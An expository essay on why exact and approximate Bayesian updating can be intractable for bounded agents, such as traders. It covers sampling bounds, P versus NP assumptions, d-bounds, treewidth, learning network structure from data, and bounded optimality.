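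where K is the number of possible signals, a the number of actions, U the largest payoff, V the best average payoff without the signal, and C the sum of the squared prior probabilities. For the investor, U = 2, V = 1.5, C = 1/2 and a = 2. Suppose they want 90% of the optimum with 95% confidence. The formula then comes to about 178 × (0.69K + 3.7) samples per state.

| Possible signals | Samples per state | Time per state, at a billion samples a second |
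|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1.9 microseconds |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 130 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 days |

A report consisting of 40 yes-or-no answers has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, so the last row is plausible. The figures are sample sizes that suffice, and an agent might need fewer. Liu proves that the number of samples must grow in proportion to K, but the proof covers only targets of at least 31/32 of the optimum (about 97%) and methods that learn from a fixed batch of simulated signals without studying the circuit. The formula also doesn't account for how likely each signal is. If ten versions of the report carry nearly all of the probability, the investor can do well by learning those ten.

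By Theorem 1, no tractable procedure can always find the exactly optimal action, even with two possible signals. Yet the first row of the table shows that in that case, 900 simulations are enough to get 90% of the optimum with 95% confidence. So approximation does help if the agent accepts a guarantee that holds on average over signals, with a small risk of failure, and if there are few enough signals to sample. Liu conjectures that a deterministic procedure could do as well with few signals, but this is still an open question.

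### Estimating the probabilities themselves

Some agents need an estimate of the posterior, for instance to pass on to someone with different payoffs. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) extended Cooper's result to such estimates in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-hard*. According to Liu's summary, the problem can remain hard even when the estimate is allowed a relative or additive margin of error.

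A relative margin allows the estimate to be wrong by some factor, such as two, so if the true probability is zero, the estimate must be zero. An agent with such estimates for Cooper's network would know whether the probability of Y is above zero, and so whether the formula has a solution.

An additive margin allows an error of, say, 0.01 in either direction. Without evidence, the agent can easily estimate the probability of Y this closely, with 95% confidence, by simulating the network about 18,400 times and taking the fraction of runs in which Y is true. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables the network has. Updating is harder because the agent must keep only the runs that agree with its evidence. Suppose the evidence is that Y is true, and only one assignment of 100 variables makes Y true. At a billion runs per second, the agent would wait about 40 trillion years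 on average for the first run it could keep.

No better method can avoid this in every network unless P equals NP. Suppose an agent could estimate any posterior with an error below 1/2. It could then estimate the probability of A given that Y is true. If A is true in every satisfying assignment, the posterior is 1 and the estimate is above 1/2. If A is false in all of them, the estimate is below 1/2. So the agent sets A to true if the estimate is above 1/2 and to false otherwise, adds this value to its evidence, and moves on to B. If the formula has a solution, the agent will end up with one. This is nearly the same as Liu's argument about guarantees after every signal, and it also depends on evidence that may be extremely improbable.

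The number of runs a simulation needs therefore depends heavily on the amount of evidence. Suppose that each observed variable has at least a 10% chance of taking its observed value, whatever the values of its parents. With three observations, at least one run in a thousand agrees with the evidence on average, and about 18 million runs give the same accuracy as before. With thirty observations, the guaranteed minimum falls to one run in 10³⁰. This simple form of sampling breaks down in markets like those Bhattacharya has in mind, which have many inputs.

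Dan Roth (1996) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that many kinds of probabilistic and logical reasoning amount to counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. For example, if every clause has two variables and none contains a negation, setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, but counting all the solutions is intractable. Roth proved that even approximating the count can be intractable for formulas this simple. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that, if a conjecture about counting in general is true, exact counting with two-variable clauses takes time close to exponential in the size of the formula.

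These theorems led to a dispute in cognitive science, where many researchers model the mind as a Bayesian learner. Critics had objected that the models require intractable computations, and modellers replied that the brain approximates them. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) pointed out that the approximations are intractable too, so the reply does not answer the objection. They did not deny that brains might use sampling or similar methods. They advised modellers to find out which features of the input make the computation slow and restrict the model to inputs in which those features are small.

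*Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* applies this kind of analysis to conversation. For example, someone might ask for "the dragonfruit", and a listener who doesn't know the word might ask whether they mean the orange fruit in the bowl. If the speaker answers, "No, the pink one," the listener knows which fruit to pass but not what the word means in general. It might apply to fruit of that color, that shape, or some combination of the two. The number of possible belief updates grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper proves that leading models of how listeners make these updates, and several variants, are intractable. People manage such exchanges without effort, so the models can't yet explain how they do it. Either listeners are computing something else, or ordinary conversation has some structure that the models leave out.

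### How often will an agent meet a hard case?

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Liu accepts that many samplers may be easy to interpret, for example because the agent can compute the likelihoods directly or summarise the signal in a few numbers. His theorems rule out a single fast procedure that works for every sampler. They leave open what proportion of samplers a good procedure would fail on, which he suggests as a topic for further research.

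Experience with other NP-hard problems is encouraging. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) point out in *AI and Intro Theory* that software can now often solve or closely approximate practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. A proof of NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up, but they now treat it as a reason to try other approaches. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026) also finds many NP-complete problems whose instances are far easier to solve than the worst case.

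This is good evidence that hard instances can be rare in practice, but it carries over to Bayesian updating only in part. One reason is that an agent can quickly check a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem, whereas nobody knows a quick way to check a posterior probability in general. If a solver for satisfiability fails, the user finds out. An agent whose estimate is badly wrong may never notice. (Simulation with discarded runs is an exception, since the agent can see that few or no runs have survived.)

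A second reason is that evidence often comes from someone with an interest in how the agent reads it. Liu's theorems imply that for any tractable selector, there is some way of generating signals that the selector can't interpret well enough. A firm with something to hide might profit from finding one and using it in its reports, whereas in nature such a case would arise only by accident. Liu doesn't show that firms can do this at will, and he leaves open whether a firm could make a report harder to interpret without changing the information it carries.

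Successful sampling shows that the problems people have tried were manageable, but a hardness theorem shows that some problems of the same general form are not. A trader can't tell from these results which kind they are facing. To defend the Bayesian model for a rich environment, one has to identify a feature of that environment that makes updating easy, such as a simple network or a small number of likely signals. Experiments would have to show whether everyday problems have such features.

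### What depends on P versus NP

Nearly all of these results assume that certain classes of problems differ, and nobody has proved any of the assumptions.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No easy solution for exact probabilities in all Bayesian networks (Cooper) | P ≠ NP |
| No easy deterministic solution for approximate posteriors in all Bayesian networks (Dagum and Luby) | P ≠ NP |
| No tractable selector for exactly optimal actions (Liu, Theorem 1) | P ≠ PP |
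| No tractable selector for nearly optimal actions after every signal (Liu's Theorem 2) | P ≠ NP |
| No tractable selector for nearly optimal payoffs on average (Liu's Theorems 3 and 4) | BPP ≠ SZK |
| Sampling secures a nearly optimal average payoff if signals are few (Liu's Proposition 1) | none |

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, Lance Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he firmly believes the classes differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that they differ and thought that an AI company might produce a proof at any time. The problem is hard partly because researchers have ruled out whole families of methods. Ladha and colleagues describe two barriers, one that blocks the standard techniques of computability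 theory and another that blocks most of the early techniques for proving that circuits must be large.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear more directly on Bayesian updating. One is the subexponential procedure for 3-SAT that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, note that it also counts the satisfying assignments, which is what exact inference in Cooper's networks requires. The procedure is still computationally demanding, though. Brunner and colleagues found that many lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker conjecture. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that no version of the procedure will ever beat the standard method used in practical satisfiability software.

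The other result concerns sums of products, the kind of calculation that marginalisation involves. Suppose each of n traders independently buys one of n assets, with known probabilities. The chance that every asset has a buyer is a sum of n! products, one for each way of matching traders to assets. With two traders and two assets, if the traders choose the first asset with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. This sum is the permanent of the table of probabilities, and computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

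On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. An agent that can only add and multiply the numbers in its tables therefore can't easily solve the traders' problem, even if P equals NP. But a computer can also manipulate the individual digits of those numbers, and Fortnow and Gasarch explain that the proofs don't exclude a fast procedure that does this.

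A proof that P differs from NP would make every hardness result in the table unconditional except those about average payoffs, which need the stronger assumption about BPP and SZK. A proof that P equals NP would overturn Liu's Theorems 2, 3 and 4, and Dagum and Luby's NP-hardness result would no longer imply that approximation is intractable. Computing exact probabilities and exactly optimal actions might still be intractable, because as far as anyone knows, counting could remain hard even if P equals NP. As Fortnow observes, a polynomial procedure for NP-hard problems could also be too slow ever to use, in which case a trader with a one-second deadline would be no better off.

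## Can the agent find structure that makes updating easy?

Bhattacharya's d-bound condition holds when the variable an agent wants to predict and the variable it has observed depend on only a few others. The agent can then ignore the rest, so the sum in Bayes' rule stays short however many variables there are. Bhattacharya argues that updating is easy exactly when this condition holds, but that an agent has no fast way to find out from data whether it does. Both claims need correcting, although the search for structure is hard in general.

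### The d-bound condition

The idea comes from the earlier example with heads or tails, up or down, and left or right. These are its eight probabilities:

| | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Tails** | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/18 |

The agent observes "up" and wants the probability of heads. The standard calculation uses all four "up" cells:

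(1/18 + 1/9) / (1/18 + 1/9 + 1/12 + 1/6) = 2/5.

An agent who leaves out the third variable and looks only at the "left" cells gets the same answer:

(1/18) / (1/18 + 1/12) = 2/5.

The "right" cells also give 2/5, because the third variable is independent of the other two. With a hundred more variables like this one, the agent could hold them all fixed and the calculation would be just as short.

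Proposition 2 generalises the example. Let α be the variable to predict and β the observed one. Bhattacharya states that the number of operations in Bayes' rule is polynomial if and only if there is a bound d such that α and β are independent of all variables beyond the bound, given some of the variables within it. The bound must stay fixed, or grow very slowly, as the environment grows, because a sum over d two-valued variables can have 2ᵈ terms. With d = 10, the agent adds at most 1,024 terms, even if the market has 20,000 variables.

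### Easy updating without a d-bound

Updating can be easy without the d-bound. Suppose a disease has a hundred tests, each with its own independent errors. Every result shifts the probability of disease a little, even after the agent has seen the other 99, so no bound smaller than the whole network holds. The agent can still update on all hundred results with about two hundred multiplications.

Bhattacharya's proof assumes that the only way to shorten the sum is to drop variables from it. An agent can also rearrange the sum, using the rule that ab + ac = a(b + c). Suppose a share price goes up or down each day, and its move depends only on the previous day's move. The chance of a rise is 0.7 after a rise and 0.4 after a fall, and on day 1 it is 0.5. To find the chance of a rise on day 3, the agent could add up the four possible histories:

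0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.565.

The agent could instead work forward one day at a time. The chance of a rise on day 2 is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and on day 3 it is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.565. Each extra day doubles the number of histories but adds only four multiplications to this method, two for a rise and two for a fall. A hundred days therefore take about 400 multiplications, while the full table has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

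### Hard updating with a d-bound

The d-bound isn't sufficient either. When an agent holds a variable fixed at some value, it is in effect treating that value as evidence. This was harmless in the table above, but the d-bound condition also covers cases where it isn't. Suppose the agent wants to predict the second test for the patient from the first section, whose first test was positive. Given the patient's true condition, both tests are independent of a third one, so the d-bound condition holds and the agent can apparently ignore the third test. The correct probability of a positive second result is 34%. If the agent sums over the patient's condition but holds the third test fixed at "positive", it gets 86%, and if it fixes the test at "negative", it gets 7%. The fixed value changes the forecast because the agent doesn't know whether the patient is sick, and the third test is evidence about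 that. The shortcut works if α is independent of the ignored variables given the evidence the agent actually has.

In the medical case, the agent can avoid the error by using the network. But some networks satisfy the condition and are still NP-hard to query. We can build one from Cooper's network for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, where each variable feeds about twelve clauses. If we replace each variable with a chain of copies, each copy takes the value of the one before it and feeds a single clause. The network grows from 899 nodes to 1,999, but each node is now independent of the rest given at most five others. So a d-bound of about a dozen holds for any pair of nodes, and 2¹² is only 4,096. The probability that Y is true given that A is true is still above zero exactly when the formula has a solution with A true, so an agent who could always compute such probabilities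 quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Treewidth

The d-bound limits how many neighbours a variable has, while the cost of inference depends on how those neighbourhoods connect across the whole network. The standard measure of this is treewidth, which one can work out as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Sort the variables into overlapping groups, so that any two linked variables appear together in at least one group.
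3. Join the groups into a tree, in such a way that the groups containing any given variable form one unbroken part of it.

The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A chain of days has treewidth 1, because the groups can be {day 1, day 2}, {day 2, day 3} and so on. The disease with its tests also has treewidth 1, because each group can hold the disease and one test. Four variables linked in a ring need groups of three, such as {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, so the treewidth is 2. A 20 by 20 grid of variables has treewidth 20.

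Exact inference works through the tree group by group, and passes on a table for the variables that neighbouring groups share. With n two-valued variables and treewidth w, this takes roughly n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps. The time is exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. For a network of 1,000 variables, at a billion steps per second, the times are:

| Treewidth | Steps | Time |
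|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4 microseconds |
| 10 | 2 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 30 | 2.1 trillion | 36 minutes |
| 40 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 25 days |

An environment with a thousand variables can be manageable for an agent with a one-second deadline, provided the treewidth is below about 20. Memory is also a limit. At treewidth 30, the table for a single group has 2³¹ entries and fills about 17 gigabytes. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives reason to think that deterministic procedures can't avoid this exponential use of memory, though the argument relies on an unproved conjecture.

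Low treewidth is enough for fast inference, and Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that it is also necessary. They translated constraint satisfaction problems, for which Dániel Marx had already proved a similar result, into Bayesian networks in a way that adds at most three to the treewidth. So any inference procedure that accepts arbitrary networks takes time nearly exponential in the treewidth, unless the exponential time hypothesis fails.

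That hypothesis has now failed, so the theorem no longer shows that low treewidth is necessary. Brunner and colleagues found that many bounds of this type still hold in a weaker form, and this may be one of them. Cooper's result doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so inference in general networks is still NP-hard.

Even before the refutation, the theorem left room for exceptions, because it covered only procedures that work on every network. For example, a warning light might come on if any of a hundred independent faults occurs. All the faults are parents of the light, so step 1 links every pair of them and the treewidth is 100. But the chance that the light stays off is the product of the chances that each fault is absent. The agent can calculate this in an instant, as long as the network stores the rule for the light and not a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether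 other special structures also allow fast inference.

They also mention that engineers who build networks by hand try to give each variable only a few parents. This tends to keep the treewidth low but doesn't guarantee it. In the rebuilt version of Cooper's network, no node has more than three parents.

### Looking for a network in data

Updating is easy for an agent that already has a network of low treewidth. Bhattacharya's trader has only a historical database and would first have to extract a network from it. In *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004) proved that finding the simplest network that fits a distribution exactly is NP-hard. They measured simplicity by the number of parameters needed to fill in the network's probability tables. The search remains NP-hard however much data the agent has, even if an oracle can tell it in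 a single step whether any two variables are independent given any set of others.

The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether deleting at most k arrows from a diagram can break every loop in it. A Bayesian network can't contain loops, and Chickering and colleagues constructed distributions for which finding a small enough network amounts to solving this problem.

Some variables in these distributions are hidden from the agent, and hiding a variable can destroy a simple structure. A network for twenty medical tests and the disease behind them needs only 41 parameters. If the database records the tests but not the disease, every test depends on all the others, and an exact network for the tests alone needs 1,048,575 parameters. A trader who can't observe what other traders know is in a similar position.

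### Bhattacharya's hardness theorem

Bhattacharya uses this result in his Theorem 1, which states that no polynomial algorithm can check whether the d-bound condition holds. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were such an algorithm. If the condition holds for a variable, the agent learns which variables make it independent of the rest. Bhattacharya takes these to be its parents, the other variables within the bound to be its descendants (those downstream of it), and all remaining variables to be its non-descendants.
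2. The agent runs the algorithm on every observed variable. The total time is still polynomial.
3. One variable is hidden. It must be a parent, a descendant or a non-descendant of each observed variable, so the results for the observed variables also determine its place in the network.
4. If every check succeeds, the agent knows that a network within the bound exists. If any check fails, it knows that none does. In both cases it has solved Chickering and colleagues' problem in polynomial time.

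Since that problem is NP-hard, Bhattacharya concludes that the algorithm can't exist. This follows only if P differs from NP, a condition his theorem omits.

A larger gap between the two problems is that Chickering and colleagues limit the total number of parameters in the network, whereas the d-bound limits how many variables are relevant to a particular one. Bhattacharya argues in his appendix that a limit on parameters implies a limit on the number of parents, which in turn implies a limit on the number of descendants, so "parameters" can be read as "parents and descendants" without loss of generality. But the disease with a hundred tests has a hundred descendants, even though its network needs only 201 parameters and no variable in it has more than one parent.

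Limits on parents and on parameters aren't interchangeable either. According to Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets*, a network of n two-valued variables with at most d parents each may need only about n + 2ᵈ parameters or as many as about n × 2ᵈ. For a hundred variables and ten parents, that is the difference between roughly 1,100 and 100,000. (Arnab Bhattacharyya, the first author, is not the Ayan Bhattacharya who proposed the d-bound.)

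Step 1 has its own problem, because independence doesn't determine which way the arrows point. *An Efficient Procedure for Computing Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Huang and Suzuki, 2024) gives the example of the networks X ← Y → Z, X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. In each, X and Z are independent given Y, and no data on the three variables could distinguish the networks. An agent who learns that X and Z are independent given Y therefore still doesn't know whether Y is a parent or a child of X.

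For a fixed bound d, the agent can check the condition in polynomial time by trying every set of at most d variables and testing whether α is independent of each remaining variable given that set. With 100 variables and sets of up to three, there are about 167,000 sets and 16 million tests, each involving at most five variables. With n variables, the number of sets grows roughly as nᵈ, which is polynomial when d is fixed. So Theorem 1 can't be right for a fixed bound, whether or not P equals NP. But this is another easy solution that can be too slow to use, and it quickly becomes impractical as d grows, since there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten variables out of a hundred.

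Bhattacharya concludes in Corollary 1 that an uninformed trader can't apply Bayes' rule in polynomial time. But in his set-up the trader observes just one variable, such as the size of an order, and could count how often the asset turned out to be worth more than its price among past orders of that size. With 18,400 such orders, the observed frequency is within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence. This holds however many other variables the market has, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about independence between them.

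Counting stops working when the trader wants to use many observations at once. Thirty binary observations have about a billion possible combinations, most of which will never have appeared in the database. To learn from such evidence, the trader has to assume or find some structure, and Chickering and colleagues' theorem is relevant here.

### When the agent knows that a simple network exists

The search can be hard even in an environment that really does have a simple structure. In the original theorem, the agent has to decide whether a small network exists. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that the problem is still NP-hard when the agent knows that one exists and only has to find it.

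They show that a fast algorithm for the promised case would also solve the original problem. We could run the algorithm on any distribution, whether or not it has a small network behind it, and check the network it returns. To do this, we count the network's parameters and, for each missing arrow, ask the oracle whether the two variables are independent given the parents of the variable the arrow would point to. With a hundred variables, this takes at most 4,950 questions. If the network is small enough and passes every test, the answer to the original problem is yes, and otherwise it is no. So an oracle makes it easy for an agent to check a proposed network, but not to find one.

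The same paper has a more encouraging result about data. Suppose that a network with at most p parameters generated the agent's records. To learn a network whose probabilities for any event are within ε of the true ones, with confidence 1 − δ, it suffices to have a number of records proportional to

(ln(1/δ) / ε²) × [p ln(2n/ε) + n log₂(p/n) ln n],

where n is the number of two-valued variables. For a disease with 99 tests, which has 199 parameters, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 590,000, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. That is a plausible size for a database of trades.

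But the method takes too long to run. It lists enough candidate networks that every possible network is close to one of them, then uses the data to compare the candidates with each other and choose one. In this example the number of candidates has hundreds of digits, so an agent may have enough data to identify the network but not enough time to do so.

The agent might settle for a network that is, say, twice as large as the smallest one. Whether finding one is easier is an open question, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues conjecture that it is also hard.

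### How large a network can programs learn?

Many programs learn networks from data. Most score possible networks by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, and look for the highest score. The number of possible networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ networks.

Exact programs guarantee the highest-scoring network, but only for small problems. Huang and Suzuki's program finds the best network for every subset of the variables, starting with single variables and building up. It reached 28 variables, which have about 268 million subsets, before memory became the limit. Integer programming, another exact approach, makes yes-or-no choices subject to constraints. Yang and Chen (2025) explain in *Inexact Column Generation for Bayesian Network Structure Learning via Difference-of-Submodular Optimization*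 that the standard version for n variables has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ choices, one for each variable and each possible set of parents. With 28 variables, that is about 3.8 billion. The usual remedy is to limit the number of parents each variable can have, but the problem is NP-hard even then, and some variables in the true network might have more parents than the limit allows.

Markets have hidden causes and often feedback too, as when prices and trades affect each other. Exact learning is even harder if the program has to allow for both. *Exact Graph Learning via Integer Programming* (2026) describes a 2025 formulation that does so but can't handle more than six variables.

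Programs without a guarantee can handle many more variables. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) reports a greedy search, which improves the network one change at a time. With at most four parents per variable, it took less than 15 seconds on every network tested, the largest of which had 200 variables. Liu, Ou-yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles*, tested 15 existing programs on problems with 1,000 variables and gave each an hour. They measured accuracy by F1, which is 1 if the program finds all the true links and no false ones. The two best programs averaged 0.71 and 0.66, in about ten minutes each. Most of the others scored below 0.4, and two returned nothing. With 10,000 variables, neither of the two best finished within 24 hours.

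Liu and colleagues then built a method that splits the variables into clusters, learns a network for each cluster and merges the results. On ten problems with about 10,000 variables, it took between 24 seconds and 35 minutes and scored between 0.69 and 0.96. Its scores for the direction of the arrows were lower, from 0.55 to 0.92. These results are impressive, but the data suited the method. The researchers generated each large network by copying a small one many times and adding a few links between the copies, so there were natural clusters to find. All the relationships were also linear.

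| Method | Variables handled | Guarantee of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with feedback and hidden causes | 6 | yes |
| Exact, without them (Huang and Suzuki) | 28 | yes |
| Greedy, up to four parents (*KG-SoftMAP*) | 200 | no |
| Best of 15 existing programs (Liu and colleagues) | 1,000 | no |
| Clusters learned separately (Liu and colleagues) | 10,000 | no |

The time these programs take may not matter much to a trader. The structure of a market probably changes more slowly than its prices, so the trader can learn a network overnight and use it the next day to update within milliseconds. The environment is then rich for updating and much less so for learning the structure. The quality of the network is a bigger concern, because a missing link makes the trader assume an independence that doesn't hold. The learned network may also have a high treewidth, and then exact updating would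 be too slow even if every link were right.

Some prior knowledge about the market can make exact learning feasible. Suppose the agent has a map of which pairs of variables could depend on each other directly. Ganian and Korchemna (2026), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning*, proved that if this map is a tree plus k extra links, the time to find the best network is exponential only in k. A map of low treewidth makes inference fast, but it doesn't generally make learning this fast. It does when the score of a set of parents is the sum of its members' scores.

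A simple network can also be hard to find. Ganian and Korchemna mention an earlier proof that finding the best chain is NP-hard, although chains are among the easiest networks to query. Finding the best tree is easy, but requiring the tree to be a chain makes the problem hard, much as requiring a single loop turns the easy assignment problem into the travelling salesman problem.

### Parity

Some dependences leave no partial clues for a search to follow. Suppose a database has 100 independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An outcome is the parity of a certain ten of them, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of the ten are 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know which ten.

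The ten variables together predict the outcome perfectly, but any smaller set does no better than chance, because the missing variables are as likely to change the outcome as not. A greedy search that adds one parent at a time therefore finds no improvement at any of the first nine steps and has no basis for choosing the right variables over the other ninety. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) gives the usual complaint about greedy search, that it gets stuck at a network that no single change can improve. In this case, the search would get stuck at the starting network, which has no arrows.

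The obvious alternative is to try every set of ten, of which there are about 1.7 × 10¹³. Even at a billion sets per second, this takes almost five hours. But there is a much faster way. Let s₁ be 1 if the first variable is among the ten and 0 if it isn't, and so on up to s₁₀₀. Each record in the database then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A version with three variables shows how this works:

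| Record | Variables | Outcome | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Subtracting equation A from equation C gives s₃ = 1. Equation B then gives s₂ = 0, and equation A gives s₁ = 1. The outcome is the parity of the first and third variables.

With a hundred variables, the agent needs a hundred independent equations, and 200 random records will almost certainly contain them. Solving them takes about 100³, or a million, steps, which take a thousandth of a second. The agent thereby finds a structure that greedy search would miss and exhaustive search would take hours to find.

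This works only if the records are free of errors. If a fifth of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a batch of 100 records is entirely correct only about twice in ten billion draws, and a single wrong equation can spoil the whole solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time procedure for the noisy version, and cryptographers have designed codes assuming that none exists.

Parity is an artificial case. In most real data, an important cause is probably associated with its effect even when considered alone, which would help explain why greedy programs do as well as they do. But parity shows how much the search depends on knowing a method that suits the structure, and an agent may not know in advance what structure to expect.

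### Learning without new facts

Economists noticed the difficulty of finding good predictors before Bhattacharya wrote about it. In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) consider someone who has a body of data and wants a few variables that explain an outcome well. They measure the fit by R², the share of the outcome's variation that a linear formula in those variables accounts for. They prove that finding a small set of variables that reaches a given R² is computationally hard.

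The number of candidate sets is the same as in the parity example. An analyst who wants the best three predictors out of a hundred can run all 161,700 regressions, but one who wants the best ten would have to run 1.7 × 10¹³. In practice, analysts often add predictors one at a time, which is fast but can miss a set of variables that are useful only together. (For parity, even the correct ten variables would have an R² of zero, because the relationship isn't linear.)

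Aragones and colleagues use this result to explain how people can learn something without receiving any new information. For example, a banker may have had the accounts of a thousand borrowers for years before a colleague points out that three ratios predict who defaults. The banker can confirm this with a single regression on the old data, and will then lend differently. An ideal Bayesian could not learn this way, because it would already have taken account of every pattern in the accounts, but a hint about where to look can help a bounded agent as much as more data.

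## What can a bounded agent do when exact updating is out of reach?

An agent in a rich environment may have no network of low treewidth and no time to look for one. Bhattacharya describes two ways it can still learn. It can replace Bayes' rule with a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores some of the available information, or it can keep Bayes' rule and impose a d-bound, whether or not the variables it ignores are independent. In his view, economists who use Bayes' rule to model learning in rich environments implicitly assume that agents impose a d-bound.

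One common heuristic is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. They look at rooms one at a time and book the first that meets all four conditions. This takes little effort, but they may pass over an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one for $149.

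Thorstad gives three reasons why using a heuristic can be rational. The heuristic may offer a better balance between the quality of a decision and the effort needed to make it. A more complex method may be beyond the agent's abilities, and nobody can be required to do what they can't. In some settings, simple rules also reliably do better than complex ones.

### What a d-bound throws away

Bhattacharya uses the standard economic definition of information to show what an agent loses by dropping variables. An agent's information is a partition, which sorts the possible states of the world into separate cells. The agent knows which cell contains the true state, but can't distinguish between the states in that cell. It knows that an event has occurred if the event includes all of those states.

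Suppose orders in a market are large or small and arrive in the morning or the afternoon. This gives four states:

| What the agent tracks | Cells |
|---|---|
| Size and time | {large, morning}, {large, afternoon}, {small, morning}, {small, afternoon} |
| Size only | {large, morning or afternoon}, {small, morning or afternoon} |
| Neither | one cell with all four states |

An agent that tracks only size knows whether an order is large, but not whether it came in the morning. An agent that tracks neither size nor time of day knows only that an order arrived.

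According to Bhattacharya's Proposition 3, a lower d-bound makes updating faster but leaves the agent with less information. Dropping a two-valued variable halves the number of terms in the sum, but it also merges the cells in pairs, so the agent can distinguish only half as many states.

Bhattacharya therefore also describes rich environments as those in which an agent has to discard a lot of information to make updating feasible. An agent that can sum over only 30 variables before its deadline has to drop two if there are 32, which leaves four states in each cell. If there are 100 variables, it has to drop 70, which leaves about 10²¹ states in each cell. Bhattacharya concludes that an agent's model of the world may differ much more from reality in a rich environment than in a sparse one.

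How far a bounded agent deviates from exact updating depends on which variables it drops. In the earlier example with heads or tails, up or down, and left or right, the agent can drop the left-or-right variable and still predict heads correctly. But Bhattacharya constructs a market in which a dealer who drops one variable never learns what an informed trader knows. Proposition 3 gives the number of distinctions an agent gives up, but not how much they matter for its predictions.

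How the agent drops a variable also matters. In the two-coin example, an agent that never recorded coin 2 would have coarser information but would still find the correct probability of heads on coin 1. An agent that had the full table and held coin 2 fixed would get it wrong. The partition describes the first agent's loss, but Bhattacharya's proofs use the second agent's shortcut. An agent that has to ignore a variable should therefore count past records regardless of that variable's value.

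Dropping variables can even improve predictions when data are limited. Suppose a trader has 10,000 past orders. Five two-valued variables give 32 combinations, with an average of about 300 orders for each. With 30 variables, almost all combinations are missing from the records, so a trader who uses every variable without assuming any structure has almost nothing to base a forecast on. This can't happen in Bhattacharya's model, where the historical database is infinitely large and so an extra variable never does any harm.

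### The best program for a given machine

An agent that can't update exactly may have many feasible procedures and needs a standard for comparing them. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that performs best on its machine in its environment.

They contrast this with three older standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best sequence of computations for each decision, allowing for the time they take. But choosing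 the sequence also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision.

Suppose a market maker has one second to quote a price, on a machine that does a billion steps per second. In 90% of cases there are 20 relevant variables, and in the other 10% there are 40. A correct quote earns 1, and a wrong or late one earns nothing. The market maker can choose between three programs:

| Program | 20 variables | 40 variables | Average |
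|---|---|---|---|
| Always search exhaustively | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always use a heuristic that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Search if there are fewer than 30 variables, otherwise use the heuristic | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

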